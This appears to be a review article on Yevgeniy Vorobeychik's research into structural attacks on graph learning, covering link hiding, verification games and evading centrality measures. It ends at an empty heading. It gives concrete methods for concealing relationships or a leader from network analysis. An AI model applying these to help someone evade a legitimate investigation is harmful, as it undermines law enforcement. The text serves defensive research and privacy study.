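# Yevgeniy Vorobeychik's research on adversarial attacks against graph-based learning

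## The problem: predicting from a network that someone has altered

Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, studies machine learning and game theory in settings where someone wants a prediction to be wrong. Some of this work concerns networks, which are records of who knows whom, which accounts follow each other, or which web pages link to which. People use these records to infer things nobody observed directly, and anyone who can change a few entries may be able to change the inference.

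A simple case is a police investigation in which detectives map a crime network by interviewing people about who associates with whom. Some interviewees are members, who lie, and others are outsiders whom the members have frightened into keeping quiet. The finished map has gaps where the members wanted them. Zhou, Michalak and Vorobeychik (2019) use this as the running example in *Adversarial Robustness of Similarity-Based Link Prediction* and ask what the detectives can still conclude.

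### Three predictions

A network, or graph, is a set of nodes and the edges that connect pairs of them. In the police case, the nodes are people, and an edge means that two people know each other. A node's degree is the number of edges it has, so a suspect with eleven known associates has degree eleven.

Vorobeychik and his co-authors study three kinds of prediction from such data. Link prediction uses the observed edges to infer whether an unobserved edge exists. For example, two suspects with many acquaintances in common probably know each other. Community detection divides a network into densely connected groups, as when an analyst searches a city's phone records for a set of people who mostly call one another. Collective classification labels all the nodes jointly, using each node's features and the edges between nodes, so an account with a bland profile looks more suspicious if most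 of its contacts are malicious.

Each method treats edges as evidence, and edges are often easier to change than the facts about a node. In *Robust Collective Classification against Structural Attacks*, Zhou and Vorobeychik (2020) point out that malicious accounts can look more like benign ones by cutting their ties with each other or linking to benign accounts. This is a structural attack, which adds or removes edges without changing the nodes' own features.

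### The people and the papers

According to his Washington University in St. Louis faculty page, Vorobeychik received his doctorate from the University of Michigan in 2008, then worked at the University of Pennsylvania, Sandia National Laboratories and Vanderbilt University before moving to St. Louis in 2018. His closest collaborator on structural attacks was Kai Zhou, then also in St. Louis. Tomasz Michalak of the University of Warsaw, and Marcin Waniek and Talal Rahwan of Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi, had started working on the subject earlier. Their 2016 paper with Michael Wooldridge, *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network*, which Vorobeychik did not co-author, is about how a person or a group can escape network analysis.

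Two preprints from September 2018 deal with hiding links, *Attack Tolerance of Link Prediction Algorithms* by Waniek, Zhou and colleagues and *Attacking Similarity-Based Link Prediction in Social Networks* by Zhou, Michalak and colleagues. The paper with the police example, from 2019, is written from the detectives' point of view. The 2020 paper on collective classification describes a way to train a classifier to withstand changes to the network.

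He has continued to work on related questions. His dblp bibliography page lists papers from 2021 and 2023 on evading centrality measures, which score how important a node is, and a 2023 paper with Michał Godziszewski and Michalak on link prediction in spatial networks. It also lists a 2024 preprint with Ying Xu and others on graph neural networks, which compute a node's representation from its own features and those of its neighbours. That preprint concerns changes to the features, so it is not about structural attacks.

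Some of his attacks on network structure do not involve prediction. *PATHATTACK* (Miller, Shafi and colleagues, 2021) cuts edges so that the shortest route between two nodes follows a path the attacker has chosen. *Optimizing Graph Structure for Targeted Diffusion* (Yu, Torres and colleagues, 2020) changes a network to steer what spreads through it towards chosen nodes. More recently he has worked on learning from human feedback. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under a linear model of preferences, one comparison per person is enough to find the option with the highest average utility, but not to measure how unequally people benefit.

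### The analyst and the attacker

Much of the earlier literature on link prediction starts from a given network without explaining where it came from. The 2018 and 2019 papers led by Zhou start with how the network is obtained, because the tampering happens at that stage.

The analyst cannot see the true network, so she chooses a set Q of node pairs and asks about each one. Each answer is "edge" or "non-edge". A question can represent an interview, a tapped phone line or a survey form, and because each takes resources, Q covers only some of the pairs. She uses the partial network from these answers to compute a similarity score for each pair outside Q, such as the number of acquaintances the two people share. She predicts a link if the score reaches a threshold she fixed in advance.

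The attacker wants to keep one or more target links hidden. A target link lies outside Q, since otherwise the analyst would have asked about it and would have no need to predict it. What the attacker can do is change some of the answers she did collect, up to a budget of k. In its basic form he may only turn "edge" into "non-edge", which amounts to deleting observed edges. Zhou and colleagues (2018) write his problem as

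minimise Σ w(u,v) · Sim(u,v), deleting at most k observed edges,

where the sum runs over the target links, Sim(u,v) is the similarity score of the pair after the deletions, and the weight w(u,v) says how much it matters to hide that particular link.

Suppose Ana and Boris want to conceal that they know each other. The police have not asked about that pair, but they have asked about Ana and Carl, Carl and Boris, Ana and Dana, and Dana and Boris. All four pairs know each other, so Ana and Boris share two acquaintances. If the police predict a link between any two people who share at least two acquaintances, they find this one. If one witness denies that Carl knows Boris, the police count only one shared acquaintance and miss the link, without anyone having to lie about Ana and Boris.

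The setup varies slightly between papers. In the 2018 paper, Waniek and colleagues let the attacker both add and remove edges within a single budget. In the 2020 work on collective classification, the classifier receives a finished network without any round of questions, and the attacker has separate limits for deletions and additions.

In the 2019 paper, the attacker knows the true network and which pairs the analyst is trying to judge, but the analyst does not know which link the attacker wants to hide. Zhou and colleagues note that for scores computed from a pair's neighbourhood, the attacker needs to know only the network around the target link. This is plausible, since two people hiding a link can usually name most of their mutual friends. The analyst can make a limited number of reliable queries, which are observations that the attacker cannot falsify.

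### Criminals and people protecting their privacy

The formula above does not depend on why the attacker wants a link hidden. The 2018 paper by Zhou and colleagues explicitly allows two readings of the problem. It can be a study of how gang members might defeat an investigation, or a study of privacy, in which the "attacker" has done nothing wrong and only wants to keep some relationships private.

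Other papers favor one side. Waniek and colleagues write about privacy, and call the two parties a "seeker" and "evaders". Their evaders are ordinary social media users, and the seeker, who analyzes the network, may be a company, a public body or a cybercriminal. They also mention that link prediction has helped to find hidden ties between terrorists. The 2016 paper on hiding communities names three groups who might benefit: the general public, oppressed activists, and security agencies that want to understand how terrorists escape detection. In the 2019 paper, the defender is law enforcement.

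The two readings differ in the consequences of an edge change. A frightened witness can deny a friendship and still keep it, while a Facebook user who "unfriends" someone has changed the real network and may have to explain why. The model counts either change as one unit of budget, which is convenient but is also a reason for some caution in applying a result from one setting to the other.

A method that helps detectives recover a gang's hidden ties will also help a government recover an activist's from the same data, and better mathematics will not prevent this.

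### Changing the input and changing the training data

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can mislead learning systems and how to build systems that resist such attacks. In their textbook *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vorobeychik and Kantarcioglu (2018) divide attacks by when they happen. In a decision-time attack, the adversary changes the case that a trained model has to judge, as when a spammer rewords a message until the filter lets it through. In a poisoning attack, the adversary corrupts the data the model learns from, which makes the model itself faulty.

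*The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vorobeychik, 2023) states the decision-time problem in a general form. A model f with learned parameters θ takes an input x. The adversary picks a change δ, with cost c(δ) of at most ε, to bring the output f(x + δ; θ) as close as possible to the answer the adversary wants. The designer defends against this by choosing θ to keep the error small even under the worst change within that limit. In practice, designers often use adversarial training, which alternates between generating attacks on the current model and updating the model on the attacked examples.

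Networks fit this form when the input is the whole network, represented by the nodes' features and an adjacency matrix. The matrix is a table with a row and a column for every node and a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge. A structural attack changes entries of that table, and its cost is the number of changed edges, so the attacker's budget is a particular choice of c and ε. Vorobeychik acknowledges that the cost functions commonly used across the field are "highly stylized" stand-ins for constraints that are difficult to model.

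He also sees the same formula in problems unrelated to security, such as a college applicant paying for test preparation to get past an admissions algorithm, or a lender trying to tell a rejected applicant the smallest change that would have led to approval. He thinks researchers working on these problems have borrowed surprisingly little from each other. But when he discusses networks, he assumes a security motive, and his examples are compromised devices and criminal organisations.

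Poisoning is more complicated. The attacker changes a dataset D into D′, the learner fits its parameters to D′, and the attacker's gain depends on those parameters. To compare two corruptions, the attacker must work out which parameters the learner would fit to each. This places one optimisation problem inside another, and Vorobeychik describes such problems as extremely difficult in general.

Link prediction by similarity score avoids this difficulty. A count of shared acquaintances has no trained parameters, so a false answer can only corrupt the input. Node classification is more complicated. Often the analyst has one network, knows the labels of some nodes and wants to predict the rest, so the model learns from the same network on which it predicts. Researchers call this transductive learning. If the attacker altered the network before training, he has corrupted both the training data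 and the input, and Vorobeychik regards this as the most meaningful threat in that setting. Zhou and Vorobeychik designed their classifier for decision-time attacks but also tested it in the transductive setting.

### What a hardness result is worth

Several theorems in these papers establish that finding the best attack is NP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem in a large class called NP. For many problems in NP, nobody knows a fast exact method, which is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An attacker who can delete ten of 1,000 observed edges has about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of deletions to choose from, but that number alone doesn't make the problem hard, because many problems with enormous numbers of options have fast exact methods. A hardness proof shows that a fast exact method for finding the best attack would also provide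 one for some problem where people have long looked for one and failed.

In the 2018 paper, Zhou and colleagues start from vertex cover, the problem of deciding whether a network has k nodes that together touch every edge, and turn it into a problem about hiding links. In simplified form, their construction replaces each node with a person and adds a go-between who knows all of them. Two people have a tie to hide exactly when an edge joins their nodes in the original network. The go-between is the only acquaintance such a pair shares, so the attacker can bring their score to zero only by deleting the go-between's edge to one of the two. So k deletions can hide every tie exactly when k nodes can touch every edge of the original network. Anyone who could always compute the best attack quickly could therefore solve vertex cover quickly too.

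The theorem gives an analyst little reason to feel safer. It rules out, as far as anyone knows, a fast method that finds the exact optimum on every network. Her opponent can succeed without the optimum, by pushing the score below her threshold on the one network he is attacking.

The problem is also easier in some important cases. For a single target link and any of nine common scores based on the pair's neighbourhood, Zhou and colleagues show that the attacker can find the best deletions in time proportional to the size of the problem. When there are many target links and the score counts shared acquaintances, repeatedly deleting the edge that lowers the total most is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the largest possible reduction. Waniek and colleagues prove hardness for the same nine scores, but remark that the situation "is not necessarily bleak" for the person hiding.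 On a phone network of 248,763 people, their simple rule for removing edges was effective at hiding a single relationship with ten changes.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the problem in their 2019 game is NP-hard for both players, so the analyst also has to settle for an approximate answer when deciding what to check.

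## Hiding a link: which connections to remove

The attacker deletes k observed edges to minimise the weighted similarity of his target links. The best edges to delete depend on the similarity score the analyst uses. Zhou and colleagues published their analysis of this problem in 2019 at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems.

### One link and a score based on shared acquaintances

A local metric uses only the neighbourhood of the pair. Let N(u,v) be the common neighbours of u and v, meaning the nodes with edges to both, and let d(u) be the degree of u. Four of the nine local metrics in the paper are:

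- Common neighbours: |N(u,v)|
- Resource allocation: the sum of 1/d(w) over every w in N(u,v)
- Sørensen: 2|N(u,v)| / (d(u) + d(v))
- Salton: |N(u,v)| / √(d(u) · d(v))

Adamic–Adar is resource allocation with 1/log d(w) in place of 1/d(w). Jaccard, hub promoted, hub depressed and Leicht–Holme–Newman all divide the number of common neighbours by a quantity that depends on the degrees of u and v.

Suppose now that the police know of five acquaintances for Ana and eight for Boris, three of them shared. The table gives the pair's score after various deletions.

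| Edges deleted | Sørensen | Salton |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.462 | 0.474 |
| Two of Boris's, to different shared acquaintances | 0.182 | 0.183 |
| Two of Ana's, to different shared acquaintances | 0.182 | 0.204 |
| Both edges of the same shared acquaintance | 0.364 | 0.378 |
| One of Ana's, to someone Boris does not know | 0.500 | 0.530 |

Deleting a shared acquaintance's edges to both Ana and Boris wastes a deletion, because removing either edge already stops that person from counting as shared. Deleting Ana's edge to someone Boris doesn't know is worse than doing nothing, because the three shared acquaintances then make up a larger part of her circle.

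For Sørensen, it doesn't matter whose edges the attacker cuts, because only the sum of the degrees counts. Salton uses their product, which is larger when the degrees are closer together, so the attacker should cut on Boris's side. Hub depressed divides by the larger of the two degrees, so the attacker should cut on Ana's side. Two cuts there leave a score of 1/8 (0.125), compared with 1/6 (0.167) for two cuts on Boris's side. An attacker who doesn't know which score the police use can still get most of the benefit by cutting edges to different shared acquaintances.

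With resource allocation, the attacker also needs to consider how many connections each shared acquaintance has. If their degrees are 2, 10 and 50, they contribute 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 to the score. Removing a link to the first lowers the score from 0.62 to 0.12, while removing a link to the last lowers it only to 0.60. An acquaintance who knows almost nobody else is strong evidence of a tie, so the attacker should remove a link to that person first.

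Zhou and colleagues prove that rules of this kind are optimal for a single target link. For common neighbours, resource allocation and Adamic–Adar, the attacker removes shared acquaintances in order of increasing degree. For the other six metrics, the attacker cuts edges to k different shared acquaintances and only has to calculate how many cuts to make on each side of the target link.

### Several links at once

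One deletion can lower the scores of several target links, so an attacker with many targets has to find deletions that work well together, which makes the problem NP-hard. Zhou and colleagues illustrate their vertex-cover proof with six people who all know one go-between. Person 2 has a secret tie to each of the other five, and persons 1 and 3 have a secret tie to each other. All six ties involve person 2 or person 3, so deleting the go-between's edges to those two people hides all six. The proof extends to all nine metrics because each is zero when a pair has no common neighbours. The construction only needs some extra acquaintances to keep degrees above zero.

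*Manipulating Node Similarity Measures in Networks* (2019) follows up on this result by studying the problem's parameterized complexity, or how running time depends on particular quantities in the problem as well as its overall size.

Hiding many links at once is easy in one case, where a gang wants to hide every tie among its members, all ties matter equally, and the score is common neighbours, resource allocation or Adamic–Adar. Zhou and colleagues prove that a greedy method is then optimal: the gang always deletes the edge that lowers the total score most at that moment. Under common neighbours, this is an edge between a member and the outsider who currently knows the most members. For example, an outsider who knows five members is a shared acquaintance for ten pairs. Deleting his edge to one member removes him from four of those pairs, and deleting a second edge removes him from three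 more.

For arbitrary sets of targets, greedy deletion is only approximately optimal, and the guarantee rests on a property called submodularity. Let F(S) be the total reduction in score from deleting a set of edges S. F is submodular if adding an edge e to a small set gains at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one:

F(S ∪ {e}) − F(S) ≥ F(S′ ∪ {e}) − F(S′) whenever S is a subset of S′ and e is not in S′.

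Common neighbours has this property. If Carl's edge to Boris is already gone, deleting his edge to Ana doesn't further reduce the number of neighbours Ana and Boris share. When F is submodular and never decreases as S grows, a classical theorem guarantees that greedy deletion achieves at least about 63% of the largest possible reduction.

That figure bounds the reduction in similarity, but it guarantees much less about the similarity that remains. Suppose the total score is 100 and the best k deletions would bring it to 0. Greedy deletion is certain to remove about 63, so it could leave 37.

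For the other local metrics, the guarantee applies to a substitute for the score. Deleting edges changes the denominators as well as the numerators, and the proof of submodularity requires fixed denominators. Zhou and colleagues therefore set each denominator to the smallest value it could reach if the attacker used all his deletions on that one term. With two deletions, the Sørensen denominator for Ana and Boris could fall from 13 to 11, so the substitute score starts at 6/11 when the true one is 6/13. After two well-chosen deletions, both scores equal 2/11. They prove that the gap between the total and its substitute shrinks as the attacker deletes more edges. But when he spreads his deletions over many targets, most denominators stay well above their assumed minimum, and the 63% guarantee does not apply directly to the true scores.

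### Scores based on the whole network

Global metrics also count indirect connections. The Katz score adds up all walks between u and v, which are routes along edges that may revisit nodes. A walk of length l contributes β^l, and β is small enough for the infinite sum to converge. If β is 0.1, a shared acquaintance adds 0.01 and a route through two intermediaries adds 0.001.

Deleting any edge of a walk destroys the whole walk, so deleting a second edge from it gains nothing. Zhou and colleagues prove that this makes the reduction in Katz similarity submodular, whether there is one target link or many. Greedy deletion applied directly to the Katz score therefore achieves at least 63% of the best possible reduction.

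Average commute time is the expected number of steps for a random walker to go from u to v and back. A long commute means low similarity, so the attacker wants to lengthen it. The commute time equals twice the number of edges in the network times the effective resistance between u and v, which is the electrical resistance between them if every edge were a unit resistor. Each deletion raises the resistance but lowers the number of edges, so the commute can get longer or shorter. The attacker can therefore search for the highest resistance for each number of deletions from 0 to k and keep whichever result gives the longest commute.

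Resistance is not submodular, so Zhou and colleagues approximate it by 1/d(u) + 1/d(v). Earlier work justified this formula for large geometric networks and some kinds of random network. For Ana and Boris it gives 0.325. Deleting two of Ana's edges raises it to 0.458, while deleting two of Boris's raises it only to 0.367, so the attacker should cut the edges of the person with fewer acquaintances. The approximation ignores whether acquaintances are shared, which is a reason to doubt it on small or unusual networks.

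The paper also includes a proof that the problem is NP-hard for Katz and commute time even with a single target link. It starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a network contains a closed route through every node exactly once. Zhou and colleagues pick a node w, attach a new node u to w alone, and attach another new node v to all of w's neighbours. They set the budget so that the attacker can reduce this network to a single chain from u through every other node to v if and only if the original network has a Hamiltonian cycle. They then argue that a chain gives the lowest possible Katz score.

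This is true only among connected networks. Zhou and colleagues state that condition in their preprint, but the conference version omits it while keeping the same construction. The node u has only one edge. An attacker who deletes it reduces the Katz score to zero, below that of any chain, whether or not the Hamiltonian cycle exists. The same deletion makes the commute time infinite. So the Katz argument works for an attacker who must keep the network connected, but it doesn't establish hardness for one who may disconnect it. The problem may well be hard in that case too, but showing this would need a different proof.

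### Experiments on synthetic and Facebook networks

Zhou and colleagues tested their methods on a Facebook friendship network of 786 people and 12,291 edges, and on synthetic scale-free networks, in which a few nodes have very many edges. The synthetic network in their published results for local metrics had 1,000 nodes. They used 20 targets and compared their methods with random deletion of the targets' edges and with an earlier rule by Waniek and colleagues.

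They report results for two local metrics, resource allocation and Sørensen. Deleting relatively few links lowered the scores substantially, while random deletion did poorly. They calculated an upper and a lower bound on the total score, and the gap between them was within 20% of the original similarity, which gives some reassurance about the substitute score, at least on these networks. Their methods for Katz and commute time also clearly outperformed the earlier rule.

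The experiments measure how far the hidden pairs' scores fall. An analyst cares whether a hidden pair still stands out, which also depends on the scores of all the other pairs.

### Removing and adding friends

Waniek and colleagues assume that the analyst sorts all pairs without an observed edge by similarity and treats the top of the list as probable links. In their 2018 preprint, they measure success by how exposed the hidden links are in this ranking, using two metrics. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a random hidden link scores higher than a random pair with no link, with ties counting as half. Average precision is close to 1 when the hidden links are at the very top of the list and close to 0 when they are far down.

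Waniek and colleagues propose two rules simple enough for a social media user to follow. One of them, closed-triad removal, has the user cut ties with people who also know the person she is hiding her connection to. If she has several connections to hide, she starts with whoever knows the most of those people. They prove that such a cut never raises the hidden pair's score under any of the nine local metrics.

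Open-triad creation adds edges. The user befriends someone whose friends she mostly doesn't know, so she now shares an acquaintance with each of them. Her potential links to these people move up the link-prediction ranking, and the hidden link may drop below them. The new friend also increases her degree, which lowers the hidden link's score on measures such as Sørensen. Strangers may reject her requests, although Waniek and colleagues cite an estimate that 55% of Facebook users accept requests from people they don't know.

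The phone-network test with ten changes used links that each metric ranked among its 1,000 most probable. Removing edges reduced both average precision and AUC. Adding edges had a weaker effect on average precision and none on AUC. The network's size is a likely reason, since it has about 31 billion pairs of people and ten new edges can lift only a tiny fraction of them above the hidden link in the ranking.

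The journal version, *How to Hide One's Relationships from Link Prediction Algorithms* (Waniek, Zhou and colleagues, 2019), set a harder task. It allowed five changes to hide three links, for randomly chosen people with at least nine contacts. Removing edges still worked much better than adding them, which had a negligible effect. On much smaller networks, adding edges helped, but less than removing them.

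They also found that random changes could leave the hidden links more exposed than before. In the table above, for example, cutting a tie to an unshared acquaintance raised Ana and Boris's Sørensen score from 0.462 to 0.500. Hiding was harder in larger and sparser networks, which puts users of large social media platforms at a disadvantage.

The rules have practical limits, as Waniek and colleagues acknowledge. The user needs to know who the other person's friends are, which may be difficult if that person isn't cooperating. And an analyst who has kept older copies of the network can look up the deleted edges. To hide the link from this analyst, the user would have to avoid making the phone call at all.

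### Changing features instead of edges

An analyst may also predict links from people's features, such as location or opinions. *Adversarial Link Prediction in Spatial Networks* (Godziszewski, Vorobeychik and Michalak, 2023) represents each node as a point whose coordinates are its features. The closer two points are, the more likely they are to be linked. The attacker may move up to k nodes, each by a limited distance, to bring the predicted probability of every target link below the analyst's threshold. This isn't a structural attack because it changes only the nodes' features.

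Godziszewski and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even when nodes have only two features. The difficulty again comes from vertex cover, because the attacker must choose at least one end of each target link to move. If the features are binary, hiding even one link is NP-hard. They propose methods for easier cases, including algorithms meant to come within a factor of two of the optimum, but for real-valued features they state that factor without deriving it. The paper is entirely theoretical, so it doesn't show how much feature changes would help the attacker on a real network.

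### Attacks on learned link predictors

One objection to most of this work is that many current link predictors are trained models rather than fixed formulas based on shared acquaintances, so an attacker can't work out the best edges to delete from the formula alone. An attacker who changes the network before training also faces the difficulties of poisoning again.

As late as 2021, Chen, Kang and colleagues noted in *Adversarial Robustness of Probabilistic Network Embedding for Link Prediction* that most work on attacking learned network models was about classifying nodes or whole networks rather than predicting links. They developed a fast way to estimate how much adding or removing any single edge would change the link predictions of a model that represents nodes as vectors.

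Later work shows that learned predictors can be attacked, though hiding a link seems to be the harder task. In *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) attacked a variational graph auto-encoder, a neural network that learns a compressed description of each node and reconstructs the edges from it. Their attacker sees the whole network and knows the type of model, but not its exact design. He trains his own model and adds up, over all of training, how each possible edge affects its prediction for the target link. He then adds or removes the edges with the largest effect, and the analyst trains her model on the altered network.

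They tested this on three citation networks, changing between 1% and 5% of the links, with 20 attempts per setting. The attack hid an existing link in 40–50% of attempts, compared with 10–15% for random rewiring. It made the model predict a link that didn't exist in 90–100% of attempts. A much simpler rule from the 2016 paper on hiding communities hid an existing link in 30–40% of attempts by removing links inside a group and adding links to nodes outside it.

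With only 20 attempts per setting, differences of a few percentage points mean little. The budgets are also generous. One of the networks has 5,429 links, so even a 1% budget allows about 54 changes to hide a single link. By comparison, if the predictor simply counts common neighbours, three deletions are enough to reduce the score of a pair with three shared neighbours to zero. On this evidence, it is harder to hide a link from a learned predictor, but an analyst still can't safely rely on one.

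Other recent attacks target different kinds of prediction. *LoReTTA* (2025) attacks models that predict links in networks that change over time. The attacker can see the training data but knows nothing about the model, and he tries to make its predictions worse overall instead of hiding a chosen link. To avoid detection, he gives false edges realistic timestamps and places them only between recently active nodes. *IGA-LWP* (2026) attacks predictions of edge weights, such as how often two people call each other. The attacker distorts the predicted weights of chosen links by changing a small number of other weights. This could matter to someone who doesn't mind the police knowing that he has met Boris but wants to hide how often they meet.

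## Protecting the analysis: which observations to verify and which method to use

An analyst who expects tampering can check some of her observations more carefully or switch to a method that is harder to manipulate. Vorobeychik and his co-authors have studied verification for link prediction and the choice of method for finding important people in a network. Other researchers have done the corresponding work on community detection.

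### A game in which the analyst moves first

In their 2019 paper with the police example, Zhou and colleagues let the analyst protect some of her observations with reliable queries, whose answers the attacker can't falsify. For example, detectives might ask several witnesses about the same friendship or monitor phone calls to confirm it.

This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a decision and the other sees it before responding. The analyst chooses which pairs to verify, and the attacker then deletes edges among her remaining observations. It is cautious to assume he sees her choice, since real detectives would try to keep it secret. The analyst doesn't know the true network or the link he wants to hide, so she works from a probability distribution over the possibilities.

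The attacker wants the lowest possible score for his one link. The analyst wants good predictions for a whole set of pairs, so she loses when a true link scores low or when a pair with no link scores high. The game is therefore not zero-sum, and an attack can help her. Suppose Carl and Dana have never met, but both know Ana. If the attacker hides Carl's edge to Ana, the analyst is less likely to predict a false link between Carl and Dana.

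### An attacker who breaks ties in the analyst's favour

If the police count common neighbours, the attacker can hide the tie between Ana and Boris equally well by deleting the edge between a shared acquaintance and either of them. Those two edges are also evidence about other pairs, so deleting one may harm the analysis more than deleting the other. Zhou and colleagues use the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, a standard solution concept that assumes an indifferent attacker picks whichever option is best for the analyst.

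This is optimistic, because a gang has no reason to favour the analyst. In games where the first player can randomise, she can often push an indifferent opponent towards the choice she prefers by adjusting her probabilities slightly. Here the analyst commits to a fixed set of pairs, so she can't do that.

The assumption also makes the attacker's problem NP-hard. Hiding a single link is easy unless the attacker must also minimize the harm to the analyst. The proof uses the maximum cut problem, which is to divide a network's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them.

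Suppose the analyst is judging whether certain pairs of Ana and Boris's shared acquaintances know each other, and none of them do. The attacker must cut each acquaintance off from either Ana or Boris. If he cuts both members of a pair off from Ana, they still share Boris and look linked. If he cuts one off from Ana and the other from Boris, they no longer share anyone. To help the analyst as much as possible, he has to divide the acquaintances into two groups so that as many of her pairs as possible are split between them, which is the maximum cut problem.

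An attacker who doesn't care about the analyst's losses can ignore all this. The hardness mainly affects the analyst's planning, because she can't quickly compute the response she is assuming.

### Choosing which edges to verify

Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that each deletion causes the analyst a fixed loss, whatever else the attacker deletes. This makes the attacker's response easy to compute, but it isn't true in general. In the maximum cut example, the effect of cutting Carl off from Ana depends on what happens to Dana's edges. They also assume that the attacker can make one deletion for every shared acquaintance. For scores where it doesn't matter whose edges he deletes, he then deletes whichever of each acquaintance's two edges causes the smaller loss. For a score like Salton, he must make a set number of deletions on each side, so he compares the losses across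 acquaintances.

In this example, the analyst's loss is 3 if she loses Carl's edge to Ana and 5 if she loses his edge to Boris. The table shows her loss for each choice of edges to verify. The last column shows her loss if the attacker breaks ties against her, a case outside the paper's model.

| Edges verified | Loss, ties broken in her favour | Loss, ties broken against her |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 5 |
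| Carl–Ana only | 5 | 5 |
| Carl–Boris only | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

With an obliging attacker, verifying only Carl's edge to Ana is worse than verifying nothing, because the attacker can then delete only the edge to Boris, which harms the analyst more. Verifying only the edge to Boris achieves nothing, so the analyst has to verify both edges to gain anything. With a hostile attacker, verifying the edge to Boris alone is already worthwhile. The advice to protect edges in pairs therefore depends partly on the assumption about ties.

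To prepare for many possible attacks at once, the analyst draws many samples, each pairing a possible network with a link the attacker might want to hide. Zhou and colleagues propose two algorithms for choosing which observations to verify across all the samples.

IDOpt, short for independent damage optimization, treats the choice as an integer program. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 if she verifies an acquaintance's edges to Ana and Boris respectively, and 0 otherwise, and let c₁ and c₂ be the costs of losing those edges. The damage from that acquaintance is

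c₂x₁(1 − x₂) + c₁(1 − x₁)x₂ + min(c₁, c₂)(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂).

With c₁ = 3 and c₂ = 5, this gives the middle column of the table. IDOpt sums the damage over all acquaintances and samples and finds the set of verifications within the budget that minimises the total. For scores where the side of the cut doesn't matter, this is the best choice under the fixed-cost assumption.

Integer programs become slow on large problems, so IDRank uses a simpler rule. For each shared acquaintance in each sample, it takes the smaller of the two costs and, if that is positive, adds it to the scores of both edges. Both of Carl's edges would get 3. The analyst then verifies the edges with the highest totals. Edges that matter in many samples rank high, but IDRank does not always choose both edges of a pair, so it can leave one exposed.

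### How much verification helps

Zhou and colleagues tested the algorithms on synthetic networks of 500 nodes and on 500-node samples from two networks of Facebook pages. In the main experiments, the analyst wanted to judge all 45 pairs among ten well-connected nodes, and the attacker hid a link between two of those ten.

On TVShow, a network of pages about television shows, the attack raised the analyst's loss by 23.5% when she used common neighbours. When both players were interested in randomly chosen nodes instead, her loss changed by less than 0.03%, because an attack on one link does little harm to an analyst who is mostly interested in other parts of the network.

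Switching to another similarity score isn't a dependable defence. Of the four scores tested, resource allocation had the smallest increase in loss on TVShow (9.5%) but the largest on synthetic networks in which new nodes tend to attach to well-connected ones (17.6%, compared with 7.2% for common neighbours).

Verification worked much better. About 5,000 node pairs could matter to the analyst's predictions. On the same synthetic networks, with common neighbours, verifying 100 of them (2%) prevented almost 60% of the damage, and verifying 500 (10%) prevented about 80%. This reduced the increase in her loss from 7.2% to roughly 3% and 1.4% respectively. Verifying a random selection of these pairs had almost no effect even at 20%, and in some cases more random checks made her predictions worse. IDRank did nearly as well as IDOpt in most tests.

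The algorithms also limited the damage from an attacker who chose between an acquaintance's two edges without bias, and from one who deleted edges at random. These results are somewhat reassuring about the tie-breaking assumption, although neither attacker was trying to hurt the analyst.

A larger concern is that the analyst was judging only 45 pairs. With 100 reliable queries, she could have verified all of them and made no predictions. In the model, however, she can't query the pairs she wants to predict. That restriction makes sense if, for example, questioning anyone about the suspects' relationship would alert them. If detectives can investigate the relationship itself, they should probably do that first.

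### Choosing a centrality measure

An analyst who wants to find the leader of a group, rather than a particular link, can rank people by a centrality measure. Degree centrality is the number of links a node has, and closeness centrality is high when a node is a short distance from all the others. Betweenness centrality measures how often a node lies on the shortest paths between others. Eigenvector centrality is high when a node's neighbours also have high scores.

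*Strategic Evasion of Centrality Measures* (Waniek, Woźnica and colleagues, 2021) studies a leader who wants to drop in this ranking. He can cut his own ties and introduce his acquaintances to each other, but he can't change ties between strangers. The 2023 paper on Vorobeychik's dblp page is the journal version.

Reducing his own degree is easy, since he only has to cut ties. Making sure that enough other people rank above him is NP-hard for degree, closeness and betweenness. For degree, suppose he can't cut any ties and needs k acquaintances to overtake him, each of whom needs k − 1 more ties to do so. If he can make only k(k − 1)/2 introductions, each must be between two of those k people. He therefore has to find k acquaintances among whom he can introduce every pair. This is the clique problem of finding k nodes in a network that are all connected to each other.

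Waniek and colleagues then let the analyst choose among the four measures or assign a probability to each. The leader sees these probabilities and changes the network connections around him. He wants to rank low but keep his influence, defined as the expected number of people that a message starting with him would reach.

They first solved a zero-sum version, in which the analyst wants to reduce the leader's influence as well as find him. Her choice of measure changed her payoff by less than 1%, but the leader's payoff depended heavily on which edges he chose. In the network behind the September 11 attacks, he could make up to three changes in 14,190 ways, but all except 60 were worse than some alternative whatever the analyst did.

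In the other version, the analyst only wants to find the leader. To keep the computation manageable, Waniek and colleagues restricted the leader to ROAM (remove one, add many), a rule from the 2016 paper on hiding individuals and communities. He cuts his tie to one acquaintance and introduces that person to several of his other acquaintances. The analyst's choice of measure mattered much more in this version. The table shows the measure she used most often in equilibrium.

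| Network | Most-used measure | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-free | Degree | 94% |
| Small-world (mostly local ties, with some shortcuts) | Eigenvector | 94% |
| Random | Eigenvector | 62% |
| September 11 attacks | Eigenvector | 89% |
| Madrid bombings, 2004 | Eigenvector | 73% |
| Bali bombings, 2002 | Betweenness | 39% |
| Facebook and Google+ fragments | Eigenvector | 86% each |
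| Twitter fragment | Closeness | 56% |

Degree works well on scale-free networks because the leader has so many edges that a modest budget hardly affects his rank. The Bali network is unusual, with only 17 people in two parts joined by the leader. For random networks and Twitter, the analyst's second choice differs between the paper's text and its table.

Waniek and colleagues recommend eigenvector centrality as a generally reliable option, but its good results may partly reflect the attacker's lack of a method for beating it. ROAM was designed to evade degree, closeness and betweenness centrality, and the 2016 paper left open how to evade eigenvector centrality.

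### Hiding a community

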